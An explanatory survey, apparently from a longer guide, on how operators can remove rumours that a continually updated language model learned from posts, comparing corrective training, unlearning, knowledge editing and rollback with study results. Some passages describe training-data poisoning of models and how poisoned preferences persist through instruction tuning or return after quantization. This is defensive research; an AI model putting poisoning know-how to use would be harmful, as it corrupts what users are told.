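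A model can inspect another model's weights without running that model. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra identified a small model poisoned during its original training in 10 out of 10 runs, but identified one poisoned by later training in only 7. Continual updates resemble the harder case because they make small changes spread across all the weights. For the model poisoned later, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the token that ends a text, and an operator could not learn from this which claim to correct.

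## Correcting a false belief by further training

If tests show that an updated model asserts a rumour, the operator can train it further on text that either omits the claim, in the hope that the model forgets it, or repeatedly states the correct fact. Tian and Rizoiu tried both methods on models that they had trained on false statements about capital cities. Omitting the false claims did not make the models forget them. Stating the correct facts fixed the models' direct answers, but in one experiment it severely damaged their ability to use the corrected facts.

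### Leaving the claim out

Earlier work gives some reason to expect forgetting. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, took partly trained versions of the open model OLMo and slipped invented passages into their ordinary training text, on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. The models met some passages once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. After each meeting, the log probability of the right phrase jumped, then sank again until the next one. The share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak is

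R(t) = (log p after t steps − log p before first exposure) / (log p at the peak − log p before first exposure)

This share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The model therefore forgets about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. In the middle version of the 7-billion-weight model, the forgetting rate a was 0.25 when the passage was repeated word for word and 0.21 when each repetition was a new paraphrase. Exact copies gave a bigger initial boost but faded faster, and by the end of the run the gains were similar. An operator who removes copies from a feed reduces how often the model sees a rumour, but the reworded versions that remain fade more slowly.

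Chang and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a fact if the gaps between exposures are too long, because it forgets what it gained from one exposure before the next. By that reasoning, a rumour that people stop posting should fade as updates continue, and so should a correction that appears only once.

The false capitals became more common with further training. Tian and Rizoiu took three models that had trained on 1,000 false statements per country, alongside 465 true ones, and gave them 2,048 more updates on geography sentences that never mentioned those countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in all three runs. In an earlier single run, the model had described all 12 countries correctly when asked for a sentence, but after this clean training it began to put false capitals in those descriptions too.

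The clean text in the main test was only 120 geography sentences, repeated many times. It may have trained the model to name cities without training it to name the right ones. But narrow text can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on 128,000 tokens of fresh background text instead still asserted the false capitals. One Llama model did so for 11 of the 12 countries, and one Gemma model did so for all 12.

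The number of exposures probably explains more of the disagreement with Chang and colleagues. Their models trained on each invented passage at most ten times, while the three Qwen models trained on 1,000 false sentences per country, three times over. The two studies also measure different things, since a false answer can lose much of its probability and still be the model's most likely answer. Churina and colleagues found something similar when they copied an unaltered model's internal state into an altered one: the more strongly the altered model preferred the false answer, the less the copying did to restore the true one. Most rumours in a large update would appear far fewer than 3,000 times, so some may fade without correction, but an operator can't assume that any particular one will.

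A model can also repeat a false claim less often without making better decisions. As the false figure of 183 faded from the replies of the models trained on misleading bushfire posts, their wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Some of that rise is ordinary drift, since models trained only on neutral text had a larger one, from 55 wrong decisions to 68. The misleading posts seem to account for the remaining gap between 86 and 68.

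### Stating the correct fact

Further training easily corrects a model's direct answers. In a single run with Gemma-2-9B, 32 presentations of each true fact were enough for the model to answer all 48 questions correctly. The correction also lasted when Tian and Rizoiu trained the corrected Llama and Gemma models on another 512,000 tokens that did not mention the countries. Afterwards, neither model gave a false capital on any of its 48 test questions.

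The researchers then had the corrected models play Guess the Capital to test whether they could use what they had relearned. In this game, a fixed program picks one of eight cities based on a model's yes-or-no answers. The experiment had two versions, each with three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text, and in the other, the false statements had been added alongside the true ones.

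| Result | False statements replaced true ones | False statements added beside true ones |
|---|---|---|
| True capital preferred in direct tests after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |

The corrected models in the first version played no better than picking a card at random, which would give 12.5%. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same correction.

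According to the paper's abstract, correction brings back the fact "but not the decisions built on it". That wording is a little misleading, since the middle row shows that the decisions mostly survived the false training and collapsed during the correction. It is as if correcting the model's answer to "Is the pool open?" had destroyed its previously sound ability to plan a Saturday.

Extra training can damage any model, so the researchers compared correction with the same amount of clean training that left the facts out, starting from both misled and clean models:

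extra cost = (misled model: accuracy after correction − accuracy after clean text) − (clean model: the same difference)

The results were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. Correction hurt the misled models much more than the clean ones in every run, but the size of the difference varied widely.

The models' yes-or-no answers had become nearly random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. The old falsehood does not explain the errors, since the program picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. In 696 games, it picked wrongly even though the model had preferred the true capital in all five direct tests.

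Nobody has explained the collapse. One possible cause is that the researchers made the false capitals by rotating the true ones around a group of 11 countries, so each country's false capital was the true capital of another. The correction had to undo all 11 swaps at once. Rumours in a feed rarely form a closed loop like this.

For well-known facts, a live feed is closer to the second version of the experiment. Posts that misstate something familiar don't remove the true statements from the model's earlier training, and other posts usually keep stating the truth. In that version, most of the game accuracy survived correction, and the differences between misled and clean models went in both directions. Breaking news is a harder case. When almost every post about an obscure person repeats the same rumour, the update may contain no true statements alongside the false ones, as in the first version.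 But the model also has no long-established answer to overwrite, a condition neither version tested.

Although accuracy survived in the second version, the corrected models still showed traces of the falsehood. The true capital's median lead over the false one was 4.5 to 5.1 in these models, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in clean models after the same correction. When the researchers told the models to play as if the false capital were right, the corrected ones did so in 125 of 165 games and the clean ones in 72. A direct question would not reveal these differences. A later rumour of the same kind might need fewer posts to bring the false answer back, although nobody has tested that.

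The evidence for these findings is limited. Tian and Rizoiu had planned the replacement experiment for nine combinations of model and subject, covering capitals, atomic numbers and American postal abbreviations. They dropped six before any false training because the clean models could not play the game reliably. In two of the other three, correction also damaged at least one clean model's ability to play, so the researchers could not attribute the damage to the earlier falsehoods. That leaves one small model, one kind of fact and three runs. The second version has a similar problem with its clean models. It also differs from the first in several details, so the researchers don't attribute its better result only to the presence of true statements.

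The failures among clean models matter to an operator too, because they suggest that the corrective text, which consisted of short sentences in a few fixed patterns, can do harm by itself. In the second version, clean models usually ranked the true capital first on two open-ended questions, but only 15 of 66 written answers began with it, while 39 began with a statement about some other country. The corrected Llama model could no longer answer simple A-or-B questions and gave unusable replies to all 768. A version that had only ever trained on true capitals failed in the same way. In one Gemma run, the researchers added practice on invented tasks of a similar form, but it did not help.

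### What instruction tuning and clean text repair

Many operators already run instruction tuning after every update, but the evidence is divided on whether it removes false beliefs. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, it removed most of a mild slant towards one brand, especially in larger models. However, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that, in a similar attack, models that had learned to favour one answer during pretraining still favoured it after the later training that turns them into assistants, in comparisons of both products and facts.

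Instruction tuning may also leave a falsehood in place where few tests would find it. Tian and Rizoiu mixed instruction examples into the false training of a Qwen3.5-9B model. The model then picked Madrid as the capital of Spain in all 150 of its games, yet preferred Beijing in all five direct tests, so the instruction examples didn't remove the false preference. The result doesn't show that they protected the model's decisions in the games, because this was one run and the original model had also won every game.

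Xing and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to repair a model after training on real posts, though what they tried to restore was ability and not accuracy about any claim. They started with the Llama 3 8B model that had trained on short, popular Twitter posts. In one treatment they increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000. In another they continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, then repeated the instruction tuning. More instruction examples helped more clearly than more web text. The last column gives the gap that remained after the best treatment for each test:

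| Test | Original model | After short, popular posts | Gap | Gap after best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 57.2 | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long text | 93.9 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 9 |
| Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 88.8 | 27.4 | 17.4 |

On these figures, the treatments reversed more than half of the decline in long-text performance, about a third of the decline in safety and hardly any of the decline in reasoning, even though the 50,000 instruction examples contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts.

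The researchers describe the damage as persistent, which is fair for the treatments they tried. But 2.4 million tokens is only about twice the amount of text in the posts, and an operator could train on thousands of times more. They also measured the gaps against the original model rather than an undamaged model trained on the same 50,000 examples. The capital experiments show that heavy training on one kind of text can reduce even an undamaged model's abilities, so part of the apparently persistent damage could be an effect of the treatment.

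Some of the reasoning loss came from the damaged model's habit of skipping steps. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini criticize the damaged model's answers, then asked the damaged model to revise them. After six rounds, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. When the damaged model criticized its own answers instead, it skipped fewer steps but made more mistakes overall, because it couldn't find the errors in its facts and logic. A model that has learned a false rumour, such as that the pool has closed, would probably have the same trouble finding the error in its answer.

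### Corrections as people post them

The corrective text in the capital experiments was better than anything a platform supplies. It matched the false text in quantity, arrived in one concentrated run, and gave the true capital in every sentence without mentioning the false one. Corrections on a platform are scarce and usually late, so an operator who keeps training on the feed and relies on later posts to correct false beliefs is using a much weaker method than the one in the experiments. If the corrections are far enough apart, the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured could undo each one before the next arrives.

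Corrections also tend to repeat the false claim. "It is false that the pool has closed" still trains the model to follow "the pool has" with "closed", and the warnings that Slocum and colleagues put in front of plausible falsehoods did little to help. A correction that states only the truth, such as "The pool is open until eight this evening", avoids this problem because it trains the model to give the right answer where it would otherwise give the wrong one.

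Some older evidence suggests that language models handle denials poorly. Chen, Shi and colleagues, in *Say What You Mean!*, asked models to write sentences from negative facts, such as that lions don't live in the ocean, and the models often failed to produce valid ones. People rarely write such facts down, so the finding may not apply to a rumour that hundreds of posts deny, and current models are far more capable. But nobody seems to have tested whether denials or positive statements correct a model better, so positive statements are the safer choice for now.

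Some rumours have no obvious positive counterpart. If posts falsely claim that police arrested a local shopkeeper, the truth is that there was no arrest. The operator can still describe what the shopkeeper was doing that day, or what the police did do. In the bushfire case, the operator would describe the charges that police brought.

In psychology, the continued influence effect is the tendency of misinformation to keep affecting people's inferences after it has been corrected. Tian and Rizoiu cite this research because it finds that a false account of what caused an event is especially hard to dislodge, and their bushfire models kept the story about arsonists after losing the number. The similarity is suggestive, but the experiments don't establish that the same effect occurs in people and models. The researchers never corrected the misled bushfire models. In the capital experiments, where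 correction did follow false training, the old falsehood accounted for few of the later errors, whereas in people the old claim itself keeps guiding their conclusions.

### What to try first

While preparing a correction, the operator can put the true fact in the prompt, through search or the standing instructions. In a small test on one corrected model from the second version of the capital experiment, this raised the number of correct games from 43 to all 55. Adding an irrelevant fact instead gave 44, so the improvement came from the fact's content, not the longer prompt. This method doesn't change the weights, and it works only when the system identifies the fact as relevant.

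The first thing to try when correcting the weights is training on a modest number of positive statements of the correct fact, in varied wording, mixed into a larger amount of fresh general text. A few dozen versions per claim is a reasonable start, because 32 presentations restored Gemma's answers. The general text should be fresh because repeating the old background text made models worse at predicting new text, while new background text made them better. Nobody has tested this exact mixture on real posts, and the advice to vary the wording is based on evidence that paraphrases fade more slowly, not on a trial of corrections.

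A correct answer to the direct question is the weakest sign of success. The operator should repeat the open requests and dependent tasks from the release test, and check whether the true answer ranks first and by how much. It should also ask about related facts that were never wrong, such as the opening hours of the town's library, because the collapse in the capital game extended to questions whose answers did not depend on which capital the model believed. Some questions should be in other languages. When Churina and colleagues trained models on English falsehoods, the models' Russian answers also got worse, but they more often became unclear than false, so a correction in English might not repair them fully.

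The most useful comparison is with a copy of the model that never trained on the rumour but received the same correction. If the operator trained two copies on different halves of the posts, as the previous section suggested, one of them can serve as this comparison. If both copies do worse on dependent tasks after the correction, the corrective text is the problem and needs to be broader or shorter. If only the misled copy does worse, the problem is the one Tian and Rizoiu found, and training on the correction for longer is unlikely to solve it. In the version of their experiment where false statements appeared beside true ones, the models preferred the true capital in 165 of 165 direct tests after 512 updates and in 163 after 2,048.

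## Unlearning, editing and rolling back

An operator can try to outweigh the effect of false posts by training the model further on accurate text, but this leaves the effect in the weights. The operator can also try to undo the effect in three ways. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain text had never been in its training data. Knowledge editing overwrites one stored claim. Rollback restores an earlier saved version of the model and repeats the later updates without the false posts.

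### What unlearning aims for

Call the training text D, the posts to forget F, and the training procedure A. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, write the goal as

unlearned model ≈ A(D without F)

The right-hand side is the model the developer would have got by training from the start without F. Two such runs with different random settings give slightly different models, so the aim is a model that is statistically indistinguishable from them. Retraining a large model just for this comparison costs too much, so most studies instead check that the model does badly on questions about F and as well as before on everything else.

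That substitute can mislead when F is a rumour. A model never trained on posts about the swimming pool would still give "closed" some probability after "the pool is", because pools sometimes close. A method that reduces this probability to zero gets a perfect score for forgetting, but the model may then fail to report a real closure.

### How the methods work

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. It raises the loss on the posts to forget, usually while lowering it on a sample of text to keep:

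objective = −loss(forget) + λ · loss(keep)

The training program minimizes this total, and λ sets the weight given to the text to keep. The loss on the text to forget has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. As in ordinary training, the push on a word is proportional to 1 − p, so it doesn't weaken as the word becomes less likely. If the developer doesn't stop the training in time, the model's other abilities collapse too.

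*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a loss meant to avoid that collapse. Developers often train models on pairs of better and worse answers, and this method keeps only the worse ones, which here are the texts to forget. Let r be the probability that the model now gives a forgotten text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. Then

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

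This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent, so the two start out equal and the multiplier shrinks as the text becomes less probable. For a 40-token post with β at 0.1, when each token has fallen to 56% of its old probability, r is about one in ten billion and the multiplier has dropped from 1 to 0.18. With β close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent again, as *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) points out.

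Representation misdirection works on the model's internal state instead of its final probabilities. If h is the state at a chosen layer, h_old is the same state before unlearning, and u is a fixed random direction, the loss is

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(keep) − h_old(keep)‖²

The first term pushes the state for the text to be forgotten towards a meaningless one of size c, and the second keeps the state for other text where it was. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which describes this method among others, concludes that unlearning mainly works by disrupting a model's focus on the keywords that support an answer. If so, a question about the same claim in different words might still elicit it.

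### Why a viral falsehood is a hard case

Much unlearning research deals with privacy, where a company asked to delete a person's data knows which records to remove. But an operator trying to remove a rumour from a model may have found only some of the posts that repeat it.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested whether image classifiers could be rid of the effects of corrupted training data when only some of it had been identified. They corrupted a small part of the training images, usually 1%, either by adding a small white patch with a false label or by swapping labels between two classes. Retraining without the identified images is normally the standard for judging other methods. Here it failed even when 80% of the corrupted images had been identified, because the model still learned the error from the rest. One method, selective synaptic dampening,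 removed the effect of the white patch with only 10% identified, but it lowered accuracy on other images and failed completely on the swapped labels.

Partial removal of false posts is likely to help least with claims that nobody has contradicted. In the earlier example, 500 distinct posts asserted the pool rumour and 300 denied it. If the operator removes 80% of the false ones, 100 remain against 300 denials, and a model that matched those frequencies would give "closed" a probability of 25%. If nobody had denied the rumour, the remaining 100 posts would be the only text on the subject and the probability would stay near 100%.

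An operator who can't find the posts that taught a model a falsehood can use the model's own false answers as the text to forget. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) builds its forget text from the model this way. When the researchers varied the share of factually correct statements in that text from none to all, the results barely changed. The researchers suggest that the text's accuracy matters less than how closely it matches what the model has memorized.

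A viral claim also exists in many wordings. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with claims from scientific papers, including 141 from papers that journals later retracted. They wrote several kinds of question about each claim, divided the questions into two sets, unlearned one set and tested both. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers, before and after unlearning. "Ascent" means gradient ascent and "preference" means negative preference optimization, both combined with training on text to keep.

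| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims in cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, ascent on set 1 | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, ascent on set 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ascent on set 1 | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
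| Llama 3 8B, preference on set 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings of a claim but don't remove the claim. The first and third rows fit that conclusion. In the other two, forgetting spread to the second set of questions, but the models also lost knowledge they were supposed to keep, so the claims may have been lost only as part of that wider damage. No model in these four runs forgot the claim in both sets of questions while keeping the rest of its knowledge.

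Unlearning a falsehood in one language can also leave it in place in another. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, trained Llama 3 8B on news articles containing invented details and then applied gradient ascent to remove them. When the false articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers. When the articles were in another language, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% of those in the original language. Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages increased false answers in English by 30%. Unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language worked in almost every case.

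Even perfect unlearning would only produce a model equivalent to one never trained on the posts. That model would probably answer that the pool is open, because older text describes it as open. It would have no information about the shopkeeper's falsely reported arrest and might give an unfounded answer. The operator still has to supply the truth separately.

### Attempts to unlearn misinformation

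Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to remove two propaganda narratives from four models of about 12 billion weights each. One was that NATO expansion forced Russia into war with Ukraine, and the other was that the United States exploits Taiwan and is likely to abandon it. As the text to unlearn, they used each model's own answers to leading questions, keeping only those that an annotator judged to endorse the narrative.

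They saved a copy of the model every 10 training steps, up to 260. Early copies mostly still repeated the narrative, while late ones often produced empty or looping text. They therefore chose a copy from each run using

score = s · (1 − g)²

where s is the share of the original endorsements that disappeared and g is the share of answers that were unusable. If three quarters of the endorsements disappear and a tenth of the answers are unusable, the score is 0.61.

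In the chosen copies, endorsements of the NATO narrative fell by 74% on direct questions, 66% on questions that attributed the claim to commentators, and 70% on questions that asked for a comparison with another explanation. For the Taiwan narrative, the reductions were 77%, 68% and 58%. Between 8% and 14% of the answers about NATO were unusable, compared with at most 4% of those about Taiwan. These figures somewhat overstate the reductions because the researchers chose the copies partly on the same questions. They also relied on an automatic labeller, and about a quarter of the answers it marked as endorsements did not meet the annotator's strict standard.

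A general benchmark would have missed some of the damage. The copy of TAIDE-Gemma chosen for the Taiwan narrative in English scored a perfect 1.0 and lost only 1.3 points on a small sample of MMLU questions, but its perplexity on ordinary reference answers rose from about 2 to 220. A copy of Gemma scored 0.98 with almost no rise in perplexity, so the damage is sometimes avoidable.

After unlearning, Gemma answered one question about the war by objecting, in a broken sentence, that Ukraine wasn't joining NATO, a reply nobody had taught it. Makovska and Fletcher think a competing explanation was already in the model and surfaced once the dominant one had weakened. If they are right, that is encouraging for unlearning claims that older training text contradicts. They also warn that suppressing a narrative can interfere with legitimate discussion. A student who asks what the Kremlin argues, for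 example, still needs an answer.

*OFFSIDE* (2025) comes closer to a platform rumour. It uses false transfer stories about 80 Premier League footballers, in models that process images as well as text. The researchers trained a model on the rumours, unlearned them with five methods, then trained it on the corrected facts. Before unlearning, the larger model scored 9.86 on how well its answers matched the material it was meant to forget. The most successful method cut this to 0.57, but the score rose to 4.55 after training on the corrections. The other four methods had almost no lasting effect, ending between 7.87 and 8.49, compared with 8.36 for a model that skipped unlearning and went straight to the corrections.

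The researchers say that the methods merely conceal the rumours, but their score can't fully establish this. Eight of the 14 questions about each picture concern ordinary facts such as the player's height. Training on the corrected facts would restore those answers too, which would restore part of the score.

### Testing whether the claim is gone

Brief further training is the most revealing test of unlearning. Xu and colleagues made Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. With one variant of gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass over that text brought it back to about 77%. Training on unrelated text also restored accuracy, though more slowly. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge had survived, because unrelated text doesn't contain the answers,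 while even a model new to the forgotten text would learn something from one pass over it. However, the researchers found one case of forgetting that seemed permanent and did little other damage.

An operator who updates a model every week runs this test unintentionally. Each update trains the model further, and if people are still repeating the rumour, that training includes the claim the model was supposed to forget.

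Compression can also bring a claim back. Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, to make it cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that rounding to 4 bits tended to restore unlearned text, while rounding to 8 bits made little difference. The likely reason, according to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), is that unlearning methods designed to spare a model's other abilities make changes to each weight that are too small to survive the rounding. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. Four bits allow 16 values, about 0.13 apart, so a change of 0.02 has only a 15% chance of altering the rounded weight. Eight bits allow 256 values, less than 0.01 apart, so the same change moves the rounded weight by two or three values.

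Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that forgetting survives compression substantially better if unlearning updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The problem may therefore be temporary. For now, the operator should test the compressed version that users will get as well as the full one.

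### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing needs no collection of posts, only the fact to change. ROME, the best-known method, treats a weight matrix W in one layer as a store of facts. The internal state k for a subject, such as the town pool, retrieves a value that leads to the answer. To make it retrieve a new value v* instead, the simplest version of the edit is

W_new = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

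Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*. The full method adds a correction to protect the values retrieved for other subjects. A successor, MEMIT, edits many facts at once.

Editing one fact in a model may require others to change. If an edit gives someone a different mother, for example, their siblings and aunts may also be different. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of 4,000 edits with questions that test whether related facts change or stay the same as they should. Counting only successful edits, the models answered on average 38% to 66% of these questions correctly. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored 29 points higher than the editing method ROME on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. In a sample of the failures, the models seldom gave the old answer, and at least 68% of the time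 they declined to answer or made a new error.

MQuAKE, another test from 2023, uses questions that need two to four facts in sequence. Edited models recalled the new fact but often failed to use it in a chain, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that results get worse with each added step. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) suggests this happens because a model works out intermediate steps in its early layers and finishes the reasoning in later ones, so an edit confined to one layer may not be where the model has to use it. For example, to answer where a family near the library could swim, an edited model would first have to identify the pool and then work out whether it is open.

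*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found high success on the edited facts but much lower accuracy on chains, in models including Llama 2 7B. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) report a gap of up to 24% in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, but this is weaker evidence. Their models were versions of GPT-2, and even on the edited facts, ROME's best result was under 8% exactly correct. Some of their rules are also doubtful, such as one under which a husband's nationality should change when the model learns that his wife is Australian.

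Editing also requires a claim with a subject, a relation and an object, like "France, capital, Paris". The pool rumour has this form, but the bushfire story doesn't, because it combines a number, a legal category and a suggestion that arsonists were to blame. An operator could edit the number without removing that suggestion.

### Why activation patching is not a repair

Churina and colleagues restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases by copying an unaltered model's internal state into an altered one. This technique, called activation patching, can look like another remedy. They replaced the state only at the last token of the prompt, and counted a case as restored if the true answer became at least as probable as the false one. Replacing three neighbouring layers didn't consistently work better than replacing the best single layer.

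Activation patching locates where the false preference takes effect but doesn't change the model's weights, so the falsehood returns with the next question. To use patching in a deployed model, an operator would have to run the clean model alongside the altered one for every question, and could then simply use the clean model's answer. Patching may still help to check a repair. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses it to judge how deep unlearning goes.

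### What rollback needs

Rollback is the only one of these methods that achieves unlearning as defined rather than approximating it, at least for training done after the saved version. The operator needs a version saved before the claim entered the training data, dated records of the data used in each update, and a way to trace the claim to the posts that contain it.

Saved versions of the model also help the operator trace a falsehood to the posts that taught it. The operator can ask each version the same questions and compare the probabilities of the true and false answers. The operator can then search the update that produced the first version in which the true answer's lead shrinks, which may come before the update that flips the answer. Within that update, the operator can start with the groups of matching posts found during duplicate removal, then compare posts by meaning to find paraphrases.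 The operator must also search the older text stored for replay, or posts from an earlier update may return in a later one.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that a rollback can be exact. The system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate at every training step. To remove examples, it restarts training from a saved version and gives them no influence, while keeping everything else in its original position. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separate reference run in every weight. The log was only 0.02% to 0.2% of the size of one saved version, but the developer must have kept it from the beginning. The demonstrations ran on a single processor, whereas large models train on thousands.

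An operator correcting a rumour doesn't need an identical copy, and an ordinary rerun without the posts would do. But the experiments also show how the cost depends on where the posts are. When the deleted examples came late in the run, Abdullah X had to repeat only 40.8% of it. When they were scattered at random, the whole run had to start again. With m scattered examples, the expected share to repeat is at least about

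m / (m + 1)

or half the run for one example and 95% for 20. Viral posts cluster in time, which lets the operator keep the updates from before the rumour. Developers shuffle the text within an update, though, so extra saved versions partway through the affected one would save little.

### A claim found four weeks late

Suppose an operator updates a model every week. A false claim enters in the second update, and the operator discovers it after the sixth. The last clean version is the one saved after the first update, so the operator has to rerun updates two through six. In general, a claim that enters in update k and is discovered after update n requires n − k + 1 reruns. They have to happen in order, since each starts from the result of the one before.

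Suppose the model has 8 billion weights and each update has 2 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 10²⁰ per update. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 67 hours for one update and about 330 hours for all five. A model with a trillion weights would need 125 times as much, or about 42,000 chip-hours for all five. The operator must also repeat the instruction tuning and the release tests, though only for the final version if the updates build on the untuned model.

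Correcting the model by further training takes very little compute in comparison. The same chip would take about two minutes to train on a million tokens, nearly all of them fresh general text. An edit with ROME changes one weight matrix and needs no training run on the posts. Testing either correction would take far more work than making it.

An operator can supply correct information through live search on the day it discovers a falsehood, without training the model. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes a related method for keeping a model from revealing certain text. The model drafts an answer, the system looks up related items on a list of things to forget, and the model revises the draft only if it contains one of them. With a list of known rumours and their corrections, the same method could catch a false answer even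 when the user's question didn't mention the rumour.

Five reruns are excessive for a single claim about a swimming pool. They make more sense if the claim is dangerous. They also make more sense if a broken filter let through hundreds of falsehoods, because they take the same amount of compute however many posts the operator removes. Most corrections have appeared by the sixth week, so the operator can filter all five updates again with fact-checks that didn't exist the first time. But the finding by Goel and colleagues applies here too, so if the search misses a fifth of the posts, the rerun may teach the model the same rumour.

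### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fact supplied through search or the prompt | The false answer, when the system finds the correction | The false belief in the weights | A lookup per question; ready the same day | Ask in many wordings with search on, then with search off |
| Further training on true statements | The false answer to direct questions | Traces of the old belief, and sometimes damage to tasks that use the fact | Minutes of training, plus full testing | Set dependent tasks, and compare with a clean copy that had the same training |
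| Unlearning | The claim in the wordings and languages used | Other wordings; no true answer in its place | A short run, plus tests of many saved copies | Use new wordings, and repeat after compression and after the next update |
| Knowledge editing | One fact about one subject | Facts that follow from it, and stories that don't fit the format | Very little computing per fact | Ask questions that need several steps, and questions about unrelated facts |
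| Rollback | What the identified posts taught the model | Posts that the search missed, including copies in the replay store | Every update since the claim entered | Compare with the last clean version, and search the new training text for the claim |
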